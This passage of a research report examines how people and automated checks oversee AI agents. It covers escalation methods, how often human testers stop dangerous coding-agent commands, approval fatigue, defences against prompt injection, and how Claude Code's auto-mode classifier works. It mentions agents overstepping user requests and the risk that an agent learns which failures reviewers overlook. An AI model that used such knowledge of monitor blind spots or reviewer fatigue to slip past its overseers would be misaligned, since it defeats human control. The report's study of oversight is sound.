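2. In advance, people label the right option in 400 example tasks. For each task, the system calculates a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate, say 15%. The system sorts the 400 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 341st as its cut-off, because 341 is 85% of 401, rounded up.
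4. In a new task, the system keeps every option whose score would be at or below the cut-off. If only one option remains, the robot goes ahead. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.9, so the system keeps any option to which the model gives at least 10% confidence. If the model gives 85% to the plastic bowl and 6% to the metal one, only the plastic bowl remains, and the robot picks it up. If the split is 55% and 35%, both bowls remain, and the robot asks which one to pick up.

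The guarantee doesn't depend on the confidence scores being accurate. If the new task comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 401. There is therefore at least an 85% chance that its score is no higher than the 341st, and whenever that is true, the right option is among those the system kept. Ren and colleagues tighten the cut-off a little so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability for the particular examples collected. With a less accurate model, the system needs help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual model with GPT-3.5, which was strangely biased toward options D and E, the system still met its target but needed help in 86% of tasks instead of 67%.

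KnowNo was tested on a real robot arm that sorted toy food by a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. The robot succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help on 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method with about the same success rate asked on 72% of steps and in every trial. If the confidence scores are accurate, KnowNo minimises the average number of options on the list rather than the number of requests for help. Ren and colleagues leave minimising interruptions to future work.

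The guarantee has gaps that matter for an agent that can do serious harm. It covers all tasks together, including those in which a person helped. If the robot acts alone in a third of tasks and the overall failure rate is 15%, it could fail in up to 45% of the tasks it does alone. Putting a metal bowl in the microwave also counts the same as putting a block on the wrong side of a bowl, so a user who cares about severity would have to calibrate dangerous actions separately. The guarantee also depends on people answering correctly when the robot asks.

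Low error rates also require many examples. With fewer than about 1/ε examples, where ε is the acceptable failure rate, conformal prediction can't exclude any option, so the agent has to ask every time. If ε is set to the break-even rate for a $1,000 refund mistake, the method needs about 320 examples. For a $1 million mistake it needs about 320,000, as many as the error-free refunds needed in the previous section by a manager who relies on an average estimate. Conformal prediction makes better use of an agent's doubts, but it doesn't solve the shortage of evidence about rare disasters.

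Later research has focused more on the person. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) cites one method that calibrates the list of options for cases where the human is likely to be wrong, and another that uses conformal prediction to allocate decisions among several experts. Both are closer to learning to defer than the earlier method was.

### Errors and interruptions add up over a task

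An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a 50-step task without an error only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). To reach 95%, it would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Both assumptions are often too pessimistic. In *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, the leading model's mistakes clustered on a few questions.

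Escalation can considerably raise the share of tasks the agent completes without an error. If the agent escalates one step in ten, those steps contain 80% of its errors, and people always correct them, the remaining error rate is 0.2% per step and the agent completes 50 steps without an error 90% of the time. But interruptions add up as errors do. The agent asks an average of five questions per 50-step task, and if they come at random, only one task in 200 finishes without any. The robot arm had three items to sort in each trial. If each item had an independent 58% chance of prompting a question, 93% of trials would include at least one, which is almost exactly the rate Ren and colleagues found.

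The share of steps an agent takes on its own is therefore a poor guide to how many jobs a company can run without a person. If somebody has to be available for nearly every job, cutting the number of questions from five to three saves some reading time but doesn't reduce the number of people needed.

### A gate built from purchasing records

Pal and Bhattacharya measured this difference in *The Stochastic Gap*, using a multinational company's records of 251,734 purchasing cases. A case typically runs from creating an order to receiving the goods, receiving the invoice and paying it, with an average of 6.3 recorded events. They sorted the situations in which someone has to choose the next step into 668 states, defined by the latest activity, the type of item, the invoice rules, the value, and whether a person or a computer was acting. A gate then escalates a decision if any of three conditions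 holds:

- the state has fewer than 50 past examples;
- the next step is too uncertain;
- the state's value score is above 0.6.

The second condition uses entropy, which measures how evenly past cases split between possible next steps. If a share π of past cases took each step, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ π log₂ π

A state with two equally common next steps has 1 bit, and a state with four has 2 bits. The highest figures in the records, around 3 bits, came mostly from approvals and exceptions that people handled. The value score is the logarithm of the average amount of money in a state, scaled so that the highest state scores 1. If that highest average were $1 million, a score of 0.6 would mean about $4,000.

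With an entropy limit of 2.0 bits, 72.2% of steps in the records pass the gate, but only 49.6% of cases run from start to finish without a person. With a limit of 1.5 bits, 53.3% of steps pass but only 7.1% of cases finish without a person, so a system described as "mostly autonomous" may still need a person in nearly every case.

The share of untouched cases rises steeply because a few situations occur in most cases. In the most recent fifth of the cases, 33 states with an entropy between 1.5 and 2.0 bits account for only 13.4% of decisions, but 69.1% of cases pass through at least one of them. Most of these states involve creating an order, recording goods or recording an invoice. A company that wants fewer interruptions should start by making the agent dependable in such common states, since improving it in rare ones would leave most cases waiting for a person.

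Pal and Bhattacharya then built a simple simulated agent from the oldest 80% of the cases and tested it on the remaining 50,347. When the gate lets the agent act, the agent takes whichever step was most common in that state.

| Entropy limit | Human touches per case | Agent's steps that match the records | Safe completion | Untouched cases in which every step matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 68.4% | 55.6% | 3.3% |
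| 2.0 bits | 2.26 | 63.7% | 49.6% | 16.1% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 61.5% | 45.2% | 23.1% |

Loosening the limit from 1.5 to 2.25 bits reduces human touches by 1.12 per case and lowers safe completion by 10.4 percentage points. If each agent decision costs 10 cents and each human decision costs $2, the looser limit saves $2.13 per case. It saves money overall only if each additional failed case costs less than about $20. The savings per additional failure fall from $24 between 1.5 and 2.0 bits to $16 between 2.0 and 2.25 bits.

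Multiplying the step probabilities gave a predicted safe completion rate of 40.4% at a limit of 2.0 bits, but the actual rate was 49.6%. This method overestimates failures because it treats the steps as independent, when the later steps of a case on a common path tend to be predictable too. Still, the agent handled 42.3% of the test cases alone at this limit, and in more than 60% of those, at least one of its steps differed from the records.

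"Correct" here only means matching what happened next in the original case. If a clerk recorded the invoice before the goods, an agent that would have reversed the order is marked wrong, while an agent that repeats a clerk's expensive mistake is marked right. The simulation also can't show what a different choice would have led to, because the records contain only what actually happened. A language-model agent that reads the documents might do much better than one that always takes the most common step. But it might also choose a step that almost nobody has taken in a familiar state, and the gate wouldn't stop it, because the gate checks only how common the state is, not the action.

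The calculation also counts every escalated step as right, which favours the stricter limits because they escalate more. If people get 90% of escalated steps right and their errors are independent, safe completion falls to about 40% at 1.5 bits and 37% at 2.25 bits, based on the average number of touches. If people get only 80% right, the looser 2.25-bit limit is slightly safer. These figures are rough, but they show that the choice of limit depends heavily on how often reviewers miss errors.

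### A randomised trial in breast screening

Medical researchers have tested selective escalation in a randomized trial that followed up the patients. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard double reading or to screening in which an AI system, Transpara, scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Transpara also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

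*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the main safety result, interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

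| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the screening process had a higher catch rate with the same rate of false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. Some of the additional cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding them is not purely a benefit. Overall, the new process saved a great deal of reading and was probably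 no worse for patients, and perhaps better.

The trial didn't test the two functions separately, so it is less clear how much of this comes from selective escalation. Removing the second reader from most scans is unlikely to have raised the catch rate by itself, so the highlighting probably accounts for much of the increase. The risk scores do account for the saving in readings, but that isn't the same as a saving in time. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes the consensus process that usually follows when the two readers disagree or both suspect cancer, which also takes time.

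It is hard to predict what people will miss, even with a good risk score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer version to 93.5%. But both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Some of those were probably not yet visible on the scan. Others may be the cases that matter most in learning to defer, which people tend to get wrong and the model fails to flag as high risk.

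At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the AI system never cleared a woman by itself. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* estimates what would happen without that safeguard, using 99,489 past screenings in Norway. If the AI alone cleared every scan with a score of 1 to 5, radiologists would have 55.4% fewer scans to read, but the system would clear 15 of the 688 women whose cancers radiologists had found. Raising the cut-off to 7 would reduce the number of scans to read by 70.8% and miss 21 of those cancers. Compared with the lower cut-off, radiologists would read about 2,550 fewer scans for each additional missed cancer. These counts exclude cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

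## How often human reviewers catch unsafe actions

The refund example has so far used an invented figure, a reviewer who stops 80% of wrong refunds. In the largest measurement of people approving a coding agent's commands, which the AI company Anthropic published in August 2026, paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. An automated check stopped 89% of the same commands.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

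Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this led over time to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic wanted an automated check to decide instead, and first compared the check with human approval. It reports the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

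A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The displayed command never ran, so approving it did no damage.

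| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A tester and the check together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the 89.0% the check stopped alone. The testers stopped only 5% of the 116 commands that the check allowed. People and software tended to miss the same commands, so a company can't find their combined miss rate by multiplying the two rates as if the mistakes were independent.

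The testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people and don't show whether any one person got worse as they tired. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the drop comes from differences between testers.

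The test environment probably lowered the catch rate, because the testers had no data of their own to lose and may have guessed, correctly, that nothing could go wrong. An engineer working on a live database has more reason to read each command. But the testers also knew that someone was watching, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many real mistakes are subtle. These conditions may have raised the catch rate. Anthropic also sells the product and published the results when it announced that the check would become the default. It reported no false-block rate for the testers, so the experiment doesn't show how well they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones.

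In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the automated check still let 11% of the commands through.

### Prompts and plans in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users click by reflex. The figure alone is weak evidence of this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the proposed actions were harmless.

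Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off, and 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands skip the prompt. Many of these rules cover an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost any code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds the same habit in 80 of 290 reports about agents working on files, and attributes it to the hundreds of prompts users would otherwise have to answer in a session. If a company requires approval for every action, users may therefore turn the prompts off and review no actions at all.

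Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. They probably also judge plans better, because a plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and users know what they want even if they can't read a shell command. Each job also has far fewer plans than actions, so reviewers are less tired when they read them. An engineer who saw "delete and recreate the environment" in Kiro's plan might well have objected.

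Suppose a coding job has 50 actions, each with a 2% chance of causing $1,000 of harm, so the expected loss is $1,000. Reviewing every action at the testers' catch rate prevents $136 of this loss and costs about $124, using the refund example's figures for checks and false blocks. Now suppose a third of the harmful actions are visible in the plan and a reviewer stops 40% of those. Reviewing the plan once then prevents $133 of the loss. If that review costs $10, the company gets nearly the same protection for about a twelfth of the cost, not counting the time people spend revising good plans.

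The 40% is a guess, because nobody knows how many of the rejected plans were unsafe. Users may have rejected most of them because they preferred another design. Plan review can stop an agent from setting out to do the wrong thing, but it does little to catch errors in execution, such as a mistyped path in a later step. Some experienced developers nonetheless treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). In interviews with 17 developers, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) similarly found that some took passing tests as a guarantee of correct code.

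### What a low catch rate does to the value of review

At a severity of $1,000, allowing a refund without review has an expected cost of $20.00. The table shows the expected cost with review when only the catch rate changes.

| Catch rate d | Cost per refund with review | Severity at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (assumed so far) | $6.49 | $156 |
| 17% (testers, early in a session) | $19.09 | $732 |
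| 13.6% (testers, overall) | $19.77 | $915 |
| 5% (testers, after 50 or more prompts) | $21.49 | $2,490 |

At the testers' overall catch rate, review saves 23 cents per refund instead of $13.51. Even that saving is uncertain, because review breaks even at a catch rate of 12.5%, which is within the 95% confidence interval for the testers' rate (about 11.5% to 15.7%, based on 143 successes in 1,053 trials). At a catch rate of 5%, the shop loses $1.49 per review. The example also assumes that the reviewer blocks 5% of good refunds, so a reviewer with a 5% catch rate does no better than one who blocks one refund in 20 at random.

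Reviewing more refunds can also stop fewer mistakes in total. Suppose the shop issues 500 refunds in a day, and 50 of them are the unusual ones with an 18.2% error rate. One person reviews either those 50 or all 500 in the order they arrive. Assume this person catches 17% of the mistakes in the first 50 reviews and 5% of the mistakes after that.

| | Review the 50 unusual refunds | Review all 500 |
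|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds stopped, out of 10 | 1.55 | 0.62 |
| Loss prevented | $1,547 | $620 |
| Cost of checks and false blocks | $120 | $1,245 |
| Net result | $1,427 gained | $625 lost |

Reviewing 500 refunds stops 60% fewer wrong ones than reviewing 50, because the reviewer is attentive only at first and spends that time mostly on routine refunds. By the time most of the unusual refunds arrive, the reviewer is approving nearly everything. If all the refunds looked alike, reviewing 500 would stop more wrong ones than reviewing any 50, but it would still cost twice as much as it saved.

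Turan's simulation of a reviewer who gets tired led to a similar conclusion, even though the simulated reviewer's lowest reliability was above the highest reliability of Anthropic's testers.

### Automation bias

A permission prompt reaches the reviewer after the agent has chosen an action, so the reviewer may be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and discount the evidence against it. This bias can lead people to act against their own stated intentions. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false alert with an instruction to shut down an engine shut it down, although the same pilots said in an interview that they would only have reduced it to idle.

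People generally perform better with more automation while it works, and worse when it fails. Failures seem most likely to harm performance once the automation selects the action instead of only analysing information. An agent that asks for approval has already selected an action, unlike one that lists the evidence and leaves the choice open.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes delivered faulty code. Each programmer did six tasks. The code was correct in two, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but broke a requirement in two. Programmers could notice this last kind of defect only by reading the code closely or writing extra tests. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. The programmers fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 defects that passed the checks and had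 a recorded outcome. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

A company therefore can't rely on reviewers to report when a task is beyond their ability. The time programmers spent on a task was a better sign of whether they had caught a defect than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though part of that difference is the time it takes to make the fix. So the catch rate d and the review cost c are not independent, and a company that wants a higher d should expect to pay for longer reviews.

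### Rare errors and fading attention

People watching for a rare signal miss a larger share of its occurrences as it becomes rarer and as the watch goes on. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises this research and related work on complacency, which shows that operators check a system less when it seldom fails. If an AI agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, a reviewer sees one wrong refund in 50. If the error rate falls tenfold, the reviewer sees one in 500 and has more time between errors to form a habit of approving.

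Reviewers caught a much higher share of bad actions in an experiment where such actions were common, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). People without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping, and seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overstepped and 5.9% of those the task required. With a reviewer this accurate, a $1,000 refund would cost the shop $10.66, so review would be worth paying for.

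The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to rarity alone. Yan's session took about 11 minutes, and each prompt gave a plain-language description of what would happen, including the amount of money or the recipient. The actions were also very different from dangerous shell commands. Participants blocked 79% of attempts to announce the user's trip publicly but only 12% of calls to the airport to confirm a flight, a call many people would welcome.

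A visible failure can restore attention, though perhaps not for long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task just before had visibly failed, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small, and across all tasks, having seen a visible failure made no difference to the catch rate.

Evidence from real work covers a longer period but is harder to interpret. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who reviewed code changes from AI agents on GitHub between January and July 2025. The reviewers approved 30.1% of the changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half, and they wrote 22% fewer comments per review at the end than at the beginning. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over those months, so the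 reviewers were not becoming more lenient overall. But the agents received updates during the period, and the study did not measure the quality of their code, so better code could also explain the increase in approvals and the drop in comments.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) reexamined the same reviews in *Beyond Lexical Metrics* and confirmed the rise in approvals, but found no decline in how varied, specific or constructive the comments were. The results are at least as consistent with reviewers having less to criticize as with reviewers having stopped reading.

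### Loss of skill

Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how operators gradually lose practice and lose track of what is going on as a machine takes over their work. Designers still expect them to step in when the machine fails, usually in the cases that demand the most skill.

Skill affects the catch rate. Among the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although only six were beginners and seven advanced. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the skill of a company's reviewers gradually fell from advanced to intermediate, its catch rate might fall by a third even if the agent and the review procedure stayed the same.

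It is less certain whether reviewing agents has this effect. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". Mitchell and colleagues cite research that links sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. But writing essays is a very different task from approving database commands, and none of this research measures how often the same reviewers catch unsafe actions before and after months of working with agents.

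### The case that agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues, of the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, start from Bainbridge's irony. They argue that much of the failure of oversight comes from how companies build and deploy agents, and that telling users to be more careful won't fix it.

They accept that someone must oversee agents, because tests before release can't cover every sequence of actions and some errors don't show in the final output. But the overseer is usually also the user, who has work to finish. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read, and the interface presents them in the form that suits the agent. The user falls back on quick judgements, such as assuming that fluent text is correct. Over time the user also does less of the underlying work and so becomes worse at judging it, an effect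 they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer".

Training could make the problem worse. Developers often train models on human feedback and may treat approval as a sign of success. If tired users approve confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, training will reward the agent for producing more, and the next round of approvals will be even less informative. An agent might also learn which failures people tend to overlook. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a potential risk but don't demonstrate it in a working product.

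Their remedies fall into six groups, each of which affects a different part of the review rule.

| Group | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's | Should raise d, but also raises c |
| Choice of decisions | The agent presents related actions as one batch | Fewer reviews, with more context for each |
| Monitoring of reviewers | The company plants known errors and counts the ones that reviewers miss | Measures d |
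| Training | Reviewers regularly do the work without AI | Slows the long-term fall in d |
| Workload | Breaks, rotation and shared shifts | Limits the fall in d during a session |
| Role design | Reviewers have no output targets and gain nothing from approving | Removes reasons to approve by default |

Rotation is the easiest option to value with Anthropic's figures. If the shop brought in a fresh reviewer after every 50 refunds, the catch rate over 500 refunds would be 17% instead of 6.2%. Reviewing everything would then gain $455 a day instead of losing $625, provided that fatigue caused the fall in the experiment. Planted errors would show whether it did, but slowly, because estimating one person's catch rate to within ten percentage points can take almost 100 of them. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could use for other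 purposes.

One of the three objections they answer is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for authority to act in the middle of a changing plan, and that agents are improving too quickly for people's habits to keep up. But people may adapt faster than this reply assumes if they see how well they are doing. Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of the rise, and the programmers' confidence barely changed.

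Mitchell and colleagues argue that clearer explanations and logs help but do not solve the problem, because they can themselves mislead and no display eliminates the fatigue of a long session. They also argue that nobody has shown that well-aligned agents will need no overseers, and that training on the approvals of tired people is a poor way to produce such agents.

### Fewer approvals or better ones

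Anthropic instead concluded from approval fatigue that people should be asked to approve fewer actions. It made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Wider research on people working with AI gives this view some support. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis of 106 experiments mentioned earlier, dealt largely with older kinds of AI. Its update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), uses AI agents to collect studies of generative AI and now covers 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of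 the two was better. The combination did better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task. This favours giving people their own decisions over having them recheck the agent's, but the result on dividing the work is exploratory, and few of the experiments resemble approving an agent's commands.

Mitchell and colleagues also want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need it, so they would remove many routine prompts. The two positions differ on whether better support can make the remaining reviews reliable, or whether people are so poor at this work that companies should give them as little of it as possible.

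*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its 290 reports to approval prompts that show a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Yan's plain-language prompts look more promising.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had less success with a redesigned display for checking a web-browsing agent's work, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. In an earlier round, people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, because they accepted wrong answers that came from a reasonable-looking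 process. Faster review is still useful because it lowers the cost of each check. In the refund example, halving the review cost to $1 lowers the break-even catch rate from 12.5% to 7.5%, although it does not make review safer.

Asking people less often doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Another group in Yan's experiment saw only ten prompts, because a model had already approved eight harmless actions. This group approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18 prompts. A third group wrote their own rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts on average. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so fewer prompts might still help in long sessions.

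No published experiment appears to have varied the number of prompts and the quality of support separately. A trial could do so with four groups of reviewers, who would see either few or many prompts, written either in the usual form or in plain language that states the consequences. If the number of prompts is the main problem, the catch rate should be higher in both groups that see few. If poor design is the problem, plain prompts should help even reviewers who see many. Detecting a rise from 13.6% to 25% between two groups, with the usual 80% chance of success, takes about 184 people in each, so the trial would need 736 people, fewer than Anthropic recruited. It would also have to record how many safe actions each group blocked, because prompts that merely alarmed people into blocking more actions of every kind would also raise the catch rate.

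Both could be true, in which case the gains multiply. In the 500-refund example, reviewing only the 50 unusual refunds stops 1.55 wrong ones. If plainer prompts also raised the catch rate on those 50 to the 59.6% that Yan measured, the reviewer would stop 5.4.

Testing for skill loss would take a longer trial. A company could randomly assign half its reviewers to do some of the work by hand every week, and plant the same errors for all reviewers at the start and again after six months. If the catch rate fell further among those who did no work by hand, showing reviewers fewer prompts would not be enough on its own, because people who rarely review and never do the work would be least able to judge the few decisions that still reach them.

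## Fixed limits and automated reviewers in place of human approval

A company can reduce the number of human approvals without giving the agent full authority. It can set fixed limits in advance, such as which files the agent can change, which servers it can reach and which actions it may never take. It can also have an automated reviewer, usually a second language model, judge each action as the agent proposes it. In the review rule, a fixed limit mainly lowers the severity S, because it restricts the damage a mistake can do. An automated reviewer replaces the person and has its own catch rate d and a much lower cost c.

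### Sandboxes, permissions and forbidden actions

A sandbox is a closed-off environment in which a program can run. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the one in Claude Code, where the operating system lets the agent change files only in chosen directories and connect only to approved servers. The agent runs commands freely within those limits and asks the user only when it tries to reach something outside them. In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

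Narrow permissions and bans work similarly. When Claude Code runs in the cloud, the agent never holds the user's real credentials for the code repository. A separate program adds them after checking, for example, that the agent is writing to the right branch. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, forbid recursive deletes in their settings. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health doesn't let the agent send emails or Slack messages without approval.

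A fixed limit can remove the need for routine human review. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed losses, one in 1,000 wrong refunds cost $900,100 and the others cost $100 each. If the payment system caps the loss from any mistake at $1,000, the average loss per mistake falls from $1,000 to about $101. That is below the $156 at which human review breaks even, so the shop could drop the reviews and pass only the rare large refunds to a person.

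But a fixed limit applies regardless of what the user wants. A sandbox that lets the agent edit a project also lets it delete the wrong file. Companies also tend to loosen limits as agents take on more work. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but a failure could now do more damage.

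### Rules based on where data came from

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, tested fixed rules for defending against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for an agent in an email, file or web page. The system labels data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. The agent can take a consequential action alone if only trusted data influenced the decision. It can also send data to people who already have permission to read it. It has to ask a person before taking any other consequential action. The rules are deterministic, so the same labels always give the same answer.

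Kolluri and colleagues built an agent, Prudentia, that takes the rules into account when it plans. If a user's ten-item to-do list arrives in an untrusted email, Prudentia can ask the user once to vouch for the email instead of asking for ten approvals.

The study measures reliance on people in two ways. The first, "human-in-the-loop load", is the total number of approvals needed on the tasks that the agent completes. The second is the share of tasks completed with at most k approvals, so k = 0 gives the share that the agent completes alone. The table shows results for OpenAI's o3-mini model on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks.

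| Agent | Human-in-the-loop load | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic data rules | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted data from the planning model | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia's load was 19.2 and FIDES's was 36.8, but Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). On WASP, a web-browsing benchmark, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. Without data rules, attacks diverted the agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. The WASP tasks suit this approach unusually well because an agent can post a comment or upvote a post without reading any untrusted text.

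The load counts only completed tasks, so an agent that fails the hard ones can appear more independent than it is. On AgentDojo, Kolluri and colleagues also assume that a person stops every harmful action that reaches them, but Anthropic's testers failed to stop some. The rules also don't prevent the agent's own mistakes. If it misreads a trusted instruction and refunds the wrong customer, it breaks no rule. Kolluri and colleagues accept this and say their rules can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks.

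### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code's auto mode uses the automated check from Anthropic's experiment with testers. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has since become the default mode on every plan. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. A language model classifier reviews shell commands, web requests and other actions that could do real damage.

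Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but leaves out the agent's explanations and the output of its tools. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and keeps out most instructions that an attacker might have planted. But the classifier also lacks some useful facts. If the agent wants to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

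The classifier has more than 20 default rules for what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on code or services the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The classifier also checks whether the user authorised the action. "Clean up my branches", for example, does not authorise a mass deletion. Auto mode also has fixed limits. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

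The classifier works in two stages. The first is quick and errs towards blocking, and the second reasons at more length about the actions the first flagged. In Anthropic's early tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. With both stages, false blocks fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

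The value of the second stage depends on how common harmful actions are. If 2% are harmful, as in the refund example, the second stage is worthwhile only when missing a harmful action is less than about 38 times as bad as a false block. If one in 1,000 is harmful, the threshold rises to about 780 times. False blocks also do little harm in auto mode, because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the work.

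After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode asks the user for approval again, or stops the process if no user is present. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, three unrelated false blocks in a row would be extremely rare, so a user asked to step in after three straight blocks has good reason to be suspicious. But this safeguard is weak if users approve most dangerous commands, as the testers did.

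### What the session and output data show

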